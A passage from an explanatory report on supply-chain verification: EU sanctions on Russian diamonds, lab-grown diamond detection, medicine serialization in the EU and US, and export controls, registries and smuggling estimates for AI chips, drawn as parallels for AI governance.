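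AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) describes this as an obligation of effort, meaning importers must make reasonable checks but need not guarantee the result. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, quotes AWDC's spokesperson advising traders to keep the email that proves they asked their supplier about origin. That email is much weaker evidence that the supplier told the truth. Traders were relieved to avoid compulsory digital tracing, which some smaller firms had not begun to adopt. Jeffay (2025), in *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds*, calls the statement an interim step, with no date yet for the digital system.

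The rules also leave several legal routes open for Russian diamonds. The half-carat threshold applies to a stone's weight when it enters the EU, so a one-carat Russian rough stone that an Indian cutter reduces to 0.45 carats falls below it. As of December 2025, the EU had set no date for banning jewellery made elsewhere with Russian diamonds. Stones held outside Russia before the relevant ban began are also exempt, and the United States has extended a similar exemption to September 2027. This is fair to people who bought lawfully, but it also lets a smuggler evade the ban by giving a false date instead of a false country of origin.

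According to Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026), Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, says he can't imagine how anyone could check every diamond. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the EU's current rules don't attempt to check every stone. Stone-level tracing suggests that such checks are at least possible for stones scanned at the mine.

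The five questions for any scheme of this kind have different answers for certificates and for tracing:

| | Kimberley certificates | Stone-level tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a chokepoint? | Export and import offices, but not the diggings | Large mines and big cutting firms; small diggers are mostly outside |
| Does the record stay tied to the thing? | To a sealed container, until someone opens it | To the stone, through cutting, if someone scans it at each stage |
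| Can an auditor reconcile quantities? | By country, in carats of rough; not after cutting | Stone by stone, since the gems must fit inside the rough |
| Who appoints the checker? | Each government certifies its own exports, and other members review it | Mostly the trade, which runs the registers and pays for them |
| Is there a test as a backstop? | None that all sides accept for a stone's origin | A new scan confirms which stone it is, but not that the first entry was true |

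### Telling grown diamonds from mined ones

Factories can now grow diamonds in weeks. In one method, a press heats carbon in molten metal under enormous pressure until it crystallises on a diamond seed. In the other, a chamber of hot gas deposits carbon on a seed, layer by layer. Both methods produce real diamonds, which even an expert can't reliably tell from mined ones by eye. They are a close physical parallel to a model's essay, which can pass for human work even though it was made by an entirely different process.

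Instruments can distinguish laboratory-grown diamonds from mined ones because the way a diamond formed leaves traces inside the crystal. Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen atoms that clustered over their long time deep underground, and these clusters absorb particular wavelengths of light. Colourless laboratory-grown diamonds usually contain very little nitrogen, and it has had no time to cluster naturally.

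A screening device therefore shines ultraviolet light on a stone and looks for that absorption. If the device finds it, it passes the stone as natural. Otherwise it refers the stone to a laboratory, because a small minority of mined diamonds also lack the absorption. The laboratory uses stronger ultraviolet light to make the stone glow and examines the growth patterns this reveals. Diamonds made in a press tend to show blocky growth sectors, those grown from gas often show fine layers, and mined stones show other patterns. The laboratory can also look for impurities, such as silicon from the gas chamber.

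Suppose a dealer has 10,000 mined diamonds with 100 laboratory-grown ones mixed in, and 3 percent of the mined stones lack the nitrogen pattern. A screener that detects the pattern perfectly refers 300 mined stones and all 100 grown ones, so three-quarters of the referred stones are natural. Treating every referred stone as laboratory-grown would mislabel those 300. The referrals are acceptable because a second test can examine different physical evidence. A teacher with a flagged essay usually has no such evidence to check.

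Under the diamond industry's ASSURE programme, an outside laboratory tests the devices used to detect laboratory-grown stones. Several devices passed no laboratory-grown stones as natural, while others passed some. Stones already set in jewellery can be harder to test, and checking thousands of tiny stones takes time and money.

Laboratory-grown diamonds are sometimes mixed with natural ones without disclosure. In 2012 the International Gemological Institute in Antwerp reported finding hundreds of laboratory-grown diamonds among stones it had received as natural. Grading laboratories have also caught grown diamonds engraved with the report number of a real mined stone. It isn't possible to tell from these cases how common the fraud is, because laboratories see only the stones that people send them. Testing the stone itself is valuable because it can show how the crystal grew even when the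 report number has been copied.

Growers can treat a finished stone to hide some signs of its origin, but its growth pattern runs all the way through. AI text is easier to disguise because someone can rewrite every sentence with little effort. A reliable test also makes some rules about names enforceable. In November 2026 France and Botswana signed a declaration to reserve the word "diamond" for natural stones (Dybis, 2026, *France and Botswana Sign Declaration Reserving the Word 'Diamond' for Natural Stones*). A laboratory could catch a seller who broke such a rule.

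The same laboratory couldn't reliably say which mine a natural diamond came from. In 2000 the head of the Gemological Institute of America told a US trade subcommittee that no practical scientific test could show a diamond's country of origin, according to Global Policy Forum. The Kimberley Process says researchers still don't agree on a method for determining origin. Diamonds are almost pure carbon, and stones from one mine can differ from each other as much as they differ from stones from another mine. Laboratory-grown stones are similarly hard to trace. The EU also bans those made in Russia, and an importer can meet the rule with a signed declaration of where the factory was, backed by invoices and shipping papers.

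## Medicines: a serial number on every package

A drug company fills and seals its own packs, so it can print a different number on each one before anyone else handles it, a practice called serialization. The European Union has required serialization for most prescription medicines since February 2019, and the United States is still phasing in its own version.

### What the code records

A square barcode on the pack holds the serial number and three other items. Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers* lists the contents of the American code, and the European one has the same four:

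- a product code, which identifies the medicine and the type of pack
- a serial number, which no other pack of that product shares
- a batch number (or lot number), which all packs from one production run share
- an expiry date

Regulators use the batch number for recalls. In August 2025, Malta recalled one batch of the diabetes injection Ozempic from patients as a precaution, after a report from its manufacturer, Novo Nordisk (Government of Malta, 2025). Everyone with a pen from that batch had to return it. A serial number lets a pharmacist check a single pack.

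EU packs also need an anti-tampering device, such as a seal, because someone could otherwise put fake pills in a genuine box. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), the official evaluation of the scheme, notes that the law sets no precise design requirements for the device, which can make it less effective.

### One pack from factory to patient

In the EU, a pack's number goes through these steps:

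1. The manufacturer prints the code and uploads it to a European hub, which is linked to a database in each country. The number is now active.
2. A wholesaler that buys from the manufacturer or its designated distributor doesn't have to scan the pack. Wholesalers check packs that come from elsewhere or look suspicious.
3. The pharmacist scans the pack when dispensing it. If the number is active, the database retires it, so that no later scan of the same number can succeed.
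4. If the number is unknown or already retired, the system raises an alert. The same happens if someone has reported the pack stolen.

Mac Namee's *FMD in Ireland* explains that a pharmacist in Ireland must then hold the pack until someone has found the cause and ruled out a fake. Pharmacists can reactivate a number they retired by mistake, but only within ten days. Irish hospitals may retire a pack's number on delivery instead of when a patient receives the pack.

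The system handles about 10 billion packs a year in 31 countries, according to a presentation by the head of the body that runs the hub (Mjaanes, 2025, *European Medicines Verification Organisation*).

### A thousand copies of one number

Suppose a counterfeiter copies the number from one genuine pack onto 1,000 fakes. If pharmacists scan every pack and retire its number, at most one fake gets through, because only the first pack scanned with that number passes. All the others set off alerts, including the genuine pack if a fake was scanned before it.

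If pharmacists checked only that the number was on the manufacturer's list, without retiring it, all 1,000 fakes would pass.

Now suppose pharmacists scan only 5 percent of packs, chosen at random. They scan about 50 of the fakes, and at least 49 of those set off alerts, but patients receive the other 950 unchecked. The scheme blocks few of the fakes, but it still reveals the fraud quickly. Even if the first fake scanned passes, the second sets off an alert, on average after pharmacies have handled 40 fakes. A fast recall could stop most of the other 960 if somebody takes that alert seriously. If the counterfeiter knows which pharmacies don't scan and sells only to them, there may be no alert at all.

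A more careful counterfeiter would copy 1,000 active numbers once each. Each number is then on two packs, and the database accepts whichever pack a pharmacist scans first. If the fake and the genuine pack are equally likely to be first, about 500 fakes pass even when pharmacists scan everything. If pharmacists scan 5 percent of packs, they detect a duplicate only when they scan both packs, which would happen for two or three of the 1,000 numbers. This fraud takes more work, since the counterfeiter needs 1,000 numbers from packs still in the supply chain. Numbers from empty boxes should already be inactive.

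The European Commission reports that in September 2023 pharmacies and other dispensers failed to retire the serial numbers on 26 percent of the packs they handed out. By December 2025 they were retiring 90 percent, according to Queirós in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. If that rate holds for all 10 billion packs, about a billion numbers a year stay active after the packs are dispensed. A fake with one of those numbers could pass a scan until the expiry date.

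Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they skip the scan because it sets off too many false alerts and delays patients. Hospital pharmacies find it a burden to scan so many packs one at a time. In Ireland, staff sometimes mistakenly leave the software in "verify" mode while dispensing, so it checks the number without retiring it.

### Eleven million alerts a year

Queirós gives an alert rate of 0.08 percent for December 2025 and a volume of about 14 billion transactions a year. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would produce about 11 million alerts a year.

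Very few of these alerts can come from fakes. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and the Commission's report of July 2024. Even if each case had involved 1,000 packs, every pack had set off an alert, and all of this had happened in one year, fakes would account for only one alert in 1,000. The EMA's count covers only medicines with an EU-wide licence, and pharmacists who don't scan will miss some fakes, but neither gap is likely to change that share much.

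The main causes of alerts are manufacturers uploading incorrect data, faulty scanners, and pharmacists retiring the same pack twice. In Ireland, the last problem commonly arose when one pharmacy or hospital retired a pack and then lent it to another, which scanned it again. The second scan triggers the same alert as a counterfeit with a copied serial number. Mac Namee advises the lender to reactivate the number or attach a note telling the borrower not to scan the pack.

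Fixing such errors reduces alerts. Ireland's rate fell to about one alert for every 2,000 packs by 2023. Finland's was about one for every 10,000 checks in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), the organisation that runs the Finnish system. At 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, that is about 45 alerts nationwide, few enough for people to investigate each one.

Where false alerts were common, the authorities relaxed the rule. During what they called a stabilisation period, a pharmacist could carefully examine the packaging of a pack that had set off an alert and then dispense it. Six EU countries still allowed this in March 2024. The exception relies on visual inspection, which the serial numbers were meant to improve on.

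### What the official evaluation could establish

The European Commission concluded that it couldn't yet measure how well the scheme works. The European Medicines Agency recorded 30 potential cases of falsification from 2011 to 2016, before the scheme began, and 11 cases have been confirmed since 2019. These figures can't be compared, because countries differ in what they count as suspected or confirmed, and nobody tracked cases consistently before the scheme.

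Fakes may also have been rare in legal pharmacies all along. All the national authorities that answered the consultants' survey thought their supply chain was safe before the EU rules. The Commission still credits the scheme with making it harder to get illegal products into legal trade and with giving investigators useful data. Both claims are plausible, and a case from 2023 supports them.

### Fake Ozempic with real numbers

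Demand for Ozempic exceeded supply in 2023, partly because people wanted it for weight loss. That October the European Medicines Agency warned of fake pens at wholesalers in the EU and Britain. Their packs had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers copied from genuine ones, so checking that the numbers existed would not have exposed the fakes. But when someone scanned the packs, the database showed the numbers as inactive.

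The EMA had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed the pens. German and Austrian regulators cited the wholesalers for breaking distribution rules, which included security checks. The case is good evidence that retired serial numbers can expose copies, though the fakes had already entered the wholesale trade.

American patients had less protection. The US Food and Drug Administration seized thousands of fake Ozempic units from the legitimate supply chain in 2023, several hundred in April 2025 and dozens more late that year (FDA, 2025). Novo Nordisk told the agency about both 2025 cases.

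For the 2023 fakes, the FDA named a single serial number, which suggests that the counterfeiters had printed the same one on many packs. According to WHO's *Medical Product Alert No. 2/2024* (2024), the combination of that serial number and the lot number didn't match any genuine manufacturing record. Checking even one pack against Novo Nordisk's records could therefore have revealed the fraud. The fakes from late 2025 had a genuine lot number, and the FDA told pharmacists to check its position on the label. The fakes had the words "EXP/LOT" to the left of the date and number, while genuine pens have them above.

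### The American system and its deadlines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act tracks each pack from owner to owner. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies may trade only with firms that have the required licence or registration. Each seller passes on a record of the transaction, and pharmacies must investigate suspicious packs. The law doesn't require pharmacies to deactivate the serial number when they dispense a pack, so it lacks the EU's automatic check for duplicates.

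The EU's database has the opposite gap, since it records the start and end of a pack's life but not where the pack has been in between. Some manufacturers want to turn the database into a full tracking system, and some national authorities hope this would also help them manage shortages.

Transaction records are useful only if they are true. The drugmaker Gilead said in January 2022 that distributors had sold American pharmacies more than 85,000 bottles of counterfeit HIV medicine over two years, using forged papers that traced the bottles to legitimate sources. Many were genuine Gilead bottles that criminals had resealed, and some contained an antipsychotic drug instead of the HIV medicine. A genuine bottle can have a genuine serial number, so checking it against the manufacturer's list might not have exposed the counterfeit. The European system would have rejected the number if a pharmacy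 had retired it when first dispensing the bottle.

Congress intended electronic records for each pack to make such forgeries harder, but the deadline has moved repeatedly. The FDA first gave the whole industry an extra year, until November 2024. RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules* reported that small pharmacies would then have until November 27, 2026.

On August 6, 2026, the FDA postponed that date by another year, to November 27, 2027, according to its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The exemption covers pharmacies whose parent company has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. The FDA wants time to finish assessing whether small pharmacies can cope, publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting. More than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers answered its survey, according to *Pharmacies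 speak up on DSCSA* (2026) from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacies.

The drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers* lists what small pharmacies can put off:

- exchanging transaction records electronically
- verifying suspect packs electronically
- answering other firms' verification requests electronically
- tracing individual packs

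Exempt pharmacies must still buy from authorized partners, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data. A pharmacy doesn't have to tell the FDA that it is using the exemption, so the agency may not know exactly where the gaps are.

### What a valid number can't reveal

Serialization works well against copies that enter the legal supply chain and are scanned by a pharmacist. Most of the falsified medicines that European authorities detect are outside that chain, often on unauthorised websites, where no one scans them. In a Europol-coordinated operation between April and November 2025, police and customs in 30 countries seized about €33 million worth of fake medicines and other illegal products, according to Pharmig's *Großeinsatz gegen gefälschte Arzneimittel* (2026). Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, detained more than 750,000 units of illegal medicines in 2025.

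Serialization was never meant to police illegal websites, so those seizures don't mean that it has failed. They may even be a sign that it keeps fakes out of pharmacies. But a patient who buys from such a site gets no benefit from the number. The EU requires legal online pharmacies to display a logo that links to an official register, but this only helps buyers who know about the logo and click on it.

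Diverted packs are another problem, because both the medicine and its number can be genuine. AzVision's *Europe faces growing threat of fake drugs, Europol warns* quotes Europol describing criminals who use fake prescriptions to obtain real diabetes pens and resell them at a higher price. The pharmacy's scan would correctly show a genuine pack, and the number would be retired before the resale. Diverted medicines can also return to legal trade. The Commission's report describes a colon-cancer medicine that thieves stole from hospitals and tampered with before wholesalers distributed it under false credentials. A database can flag stolen packs only after somebody reports them, and a refrigerated medicine may have spoiled by then even if nobody has altered it.

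### Why packs are easier to track than ore

A pack stays the same object from the factory to the patient, while a smelter melts many bags of ore together. The database can therefore reconcile quantities automatically, without an auditor comparing totals afterwards. If a manufacturer uploads 100,000 serial numbers, pharmacies can retire at most 100,000, however many packs are in circulation.

The first entry is also more trustworthy for medicines than for coltan. A drug manufacturer loses sales to fakes and has its name on the box, so it has good reason to upload the correct serial numbers. Exporters who tagged smuggled coltan from Rubaya profited from falsifying the first entry.

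The European system includes more than 124,000 pharmacies, so there is no small group of sites to watch at the end of the chain. The system can work without one because a scan takes seconds and a pharmacy, unlike a foreign smelter, needs a licence from the government that enforces the rules. The government therefore has power over any pharmacy that refuses to scan. By March 2024, only six pharmacies in the participating countries were still unconnected.

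If the paperwork is in doubt, a laboratory can compare the medicine with the manufacturer's known recipe. Tests on the 2023 American pens found that even the needles were counterfeit. Medicines are easier to check than ore or diamonds because the laboratory doesn't need to work out where the contents came from.

Manufacturers pay for the system, and non-profit bodies representing manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies run it. The European Commission found that these groups sometimes disagreed about how to use the data, and that national authorities couldn't easily trace a suspicious pack across borders, although the law entitles them to the pack's record. One weakness of this arrangement is that the industry runs its own checks, though here the manufacturers share the regulator's interest in catching fakes.

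Retiring a serial number wouldn't work for finished AI output. A patient uses up a pack of medicine, but any number of people can honestly read or forward the same text. A watermark or signed label on that text must therefore stay valid after the first check, so a second check can't expose a copy.

### A genuine pack with bad ingredients

The serial number identifies a package but doesn't certify its contents. In 2025, German pharmacists reported 1,530 formulation faults, such as problems with consistency, and 1,916 mechanical defects to their professional drug commission, according to ABDA's *Meldungen von Arzneimittelrisiken an die Arzneimittelkommission* (2026). Those packs would have passed a scan if their serial numbers were active.

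The ingredients can also be fake. IDDO's *Medical Product Alerts* lists a 2024 warning from the World Health Organization about falsified propylene glycol, a solvent used in syrups. If a legitimate company unknowingly bought some and made 50,000 bottles of cough syrup with it, every bottle would have a valid serial number and an intact seal. Preventing this takes different rules, which require manufacturers to vet their suppliers and test ingredients before using them, and inspectors to visit the factory.

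Those rules are the closer parallel to controlling what goes into an AI model. Serialization is strong evidence that a regulator can track a finished product from its maker to its user. A signed record could similarly confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, but that confirmation wouldn't show whether the developer had trained it on pirated books.

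## Computing power as a controlled input

Computing power looks like the easiest of AI's inputs for developers and regulators to record or limit, because it comes from chips that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

### The case for watching chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through computing power, which rests on four properties of that input. Computing power is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count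 chips and look up how fast each one runs. The fourth property is that only a few firms can make the chips.

Sastry and colleagues score computing power high on all four properties. They score training data low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on the other two.

Supporters of controls on computing power want governments to monitor training as well as use, because a finished model is much harder to track than a training run. Someone can run a copy on modest hardware, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released.

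### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure that some laws use as a threshold, and to finish in 100 days. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the number of chips is:

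10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

With cooling and networking, an H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need about 40 megawatts. A developer could hardly hide that demand from the electricity company. Chips four times as fast would cut the number needed to about 7,200, and a developer willing to wait 200 days could halve that number.

A university with 200 H100s would need about 40 years for the same run. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls.

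### From the chip factory to the user

The supply chain is narrow at the top and wide at the bottom.

| Stage | Who does it | What export rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | One firm, ASML in the Netherlands | Sale of the machines to China |
| Making the processors | Mostly one firm, TSMC in Taiwan | Which designers' chips a factory may make freely |
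| Making high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | A handful of firms | Sale of the memory |
| Designing and selling AI chips | A few firms, led by Nvidia | Sale of the chips |
| Building and reselling servers | Many firms | Resale and transfer |
| Running data centres | A few giants and many smaller operators | Since November 2026, large-scale rental to Chinese firms |

Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip. Other designers have since grown. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, equalled about 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator who watched only Nvidia would miss these chips. Chip factories and their machines are a more durable chokepoint, because a new competitor would need years and billions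 of dollars to match them.

Memory is a further chokepoint, and Holland & Knight (2024) describes the American controls on it that date from December of that year.

The duty closest to a smelter's falls on chip factories, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. If an advanced chip's designer isn't on an approved or authorised list, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip until someone produces evidence that it isn't. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through a front company. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

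### Licences and customer checks

An export licence lets a government examine a sale before the goods leave. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this extension in May 2026 because changes to other rules had left exporters unsure whether the requirement covered Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries.

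Since January 2026, BIS has considered case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Under the rule in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must check the capabilities of every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users with Chinese parent companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exported computing power can't exceed half of what the applicant ships to American customers.

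A laboratory can confirm what a chip does, but an export licence is much weaker evidence of where the chip will be a year later. The exporter knows its customer but may know nothing about anyone who later buys the chip from that customer.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already log which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of controlling computing power and rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records are rated "currently deployable" because providers already keep these logs. Software can also use such signals to recognise AI training, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

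Ansari rates "know your customer" checks a step lower, as "near-term", meaning they need more engineering but no fundamental research. A provider would verify who owns the customer and what the chips are for, much as a bank does. It could also count chip-hours without looking at the customer's code or data. The run in the example takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a provider might ask questions once a customer reaches 7 million. A single provider can do this easily enough, but a customer can divide the work among several providers, each of which sees only a small account, and a company with its own chips avoids the check altogether.

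### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would work like the database of medicine packs. Each chip would have its own number, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia has 20,000 registered chips and inspectors find 14,000 in its racks. The other 6,000 might be in storage, back at the factory for repair or at another of the company's sites. The company would have to show inspectors the missing chips or paperwork accounting for them. Ansari rates registries as near-term and physical inspection as deployable now, although inspection takes a lot of labour.

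Location checks could reduce the labour of verifying where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since network congestion could also cause the delay.

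Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In April 2026 the review rated the software version near-term, and by December Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help verify the identity and location of its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. Even a perfect location check can't reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

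### Limits inside the chip

The most ambitious proposals would build the control into the hardware. A chip could count its own operations, or require a periodically renewed digital licence and slow to 1 percent of its speed without one. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each guard an essential part of the chip. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a percent.

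Unlike a licence at the point of sale, these limits could still apply to a chip after it had been smuggled. But no working prototype exists. Ansari's review gives an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Whoever holds the chip can also attack it with laboratory tools. Ansari thinks that because perfect protection isn't available, the realistic goal is to make cheating expensive and ensure that it leaves evidence.

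Ansari's main finding is that the controls that work now mostly collect records or enforce paperwork, while a treaty between rivals would need metering and proofs that are still being developed in the laboratory. Even the domestic laws in the review depend on developers to report their own computing power, with no independent technical check.

### How many chips have leaked

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 with the same alleged route, in which shell companies used false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

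Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. They usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power.

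An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) covers only 2024 and ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Both estimates have wide ranges because they extrapolate from known cases, which requires guessing what share of smuggling is detected.

Trade records provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, but some of it might have other causes, for example if the two customs services classify goods differently or record different countries for goods in transit. The records don't identify which chips were in the servers.

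Nvidia has played down smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If leading designers' chips add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the smuggled chips are only about 3 percent of that total, but they can still be a third of what China has.

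A rule meant to prevent a dangerous training run should be judged by comparing the number of available chips with the number the run needs. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, if pooled, would be enough for ten of the 29,000-chip runs at once, though smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes pooling harder. The controls may well have slowed Chinese developers, but they haven't kept frontier-scale computing power out of the country.

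### What Nvidia told the Senate

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang said the smuggling occurred after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

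Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips. Chris McGuire recounts its history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, weeks after Washington extended its controls to Chinese-owned firms abroad, a new Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

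Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed may also have sent chips into China, but investigators have not determined whether it did, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that he did not know of any diversion at the time. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips through Nvidia's other customers.

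McGuire calls this at least a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. As in the coltan trade, the company's papers could be accurate about where it was registered and still mislead a supplier about whom it served.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese developer can train AI on chips it doesn't possess. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

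Rental also complicates the evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell, a newer Nvidia chip that the US restricts, in Chinese models. If the method is sound, researchers can tell from a finished model what kind of chip its developer used, but not whether the chip was in Shanghai or rented in Malaysia.

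The US government tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

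"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chip in the example does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 16,000, so the threshold is 750 chips, about a fortieth of the number the example run needs.

The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system, to stop a customer from staying under the threshold by renting 750 chips at each of 39 data centres. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't buy chips for a Brazilian bank and quietly switch them to a Chinese laboratory. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

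The rule separately requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

Much depends on what the exporter knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore the obvious. But Huang told senators that identifying end users is a real problem because the end users aren't Nvidia's customers. McGuire points to another gap in the rules, which don't prohibit sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

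McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the ban on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including an older type that ASML still sells to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the rental gap.

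### Could the controls backfire?

Critics argue that cutting a country off from chips encourages it to make its own, which no American registry or licence would cover. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rentals abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributes most of this to domestic companies and remote access.

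Defenders reply that the substitutes are still worse and scarcer. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but many had defects and they were spread among developers, which made large training runs difficult. Big Chinese companies were still ordering Nvidia's chips. These figures are more than a year old, and the experts in Ansari's review disagree about how quickly China is catching up. One thinks self-sufficiency is years or even decades away, while another sees Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs.

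Limits built into hardware would take most of a decade to spread, and the United States and its allies can require them only while they control the chip factories. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines could prolong that control, though they also give China more reason to end it.

Technical progress could also weaken the chokepoint. Developers are learning to spread one training run across distant sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to notice.

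Controls also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A Brazilian hospital group that wants its own AI servers may now have to wait for an American licence. Monitoring can expose trade secrets or private data, and power readings can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Sastry and colleagues would restrict controls to industrial-scale computing, use techniques that protect privacy, and regularly review the list of restricted technology. These precautions would spare most researchers, but they are less help to a mid-sized cloud company in Singapore that has to investigate who ultimately owns its customers.

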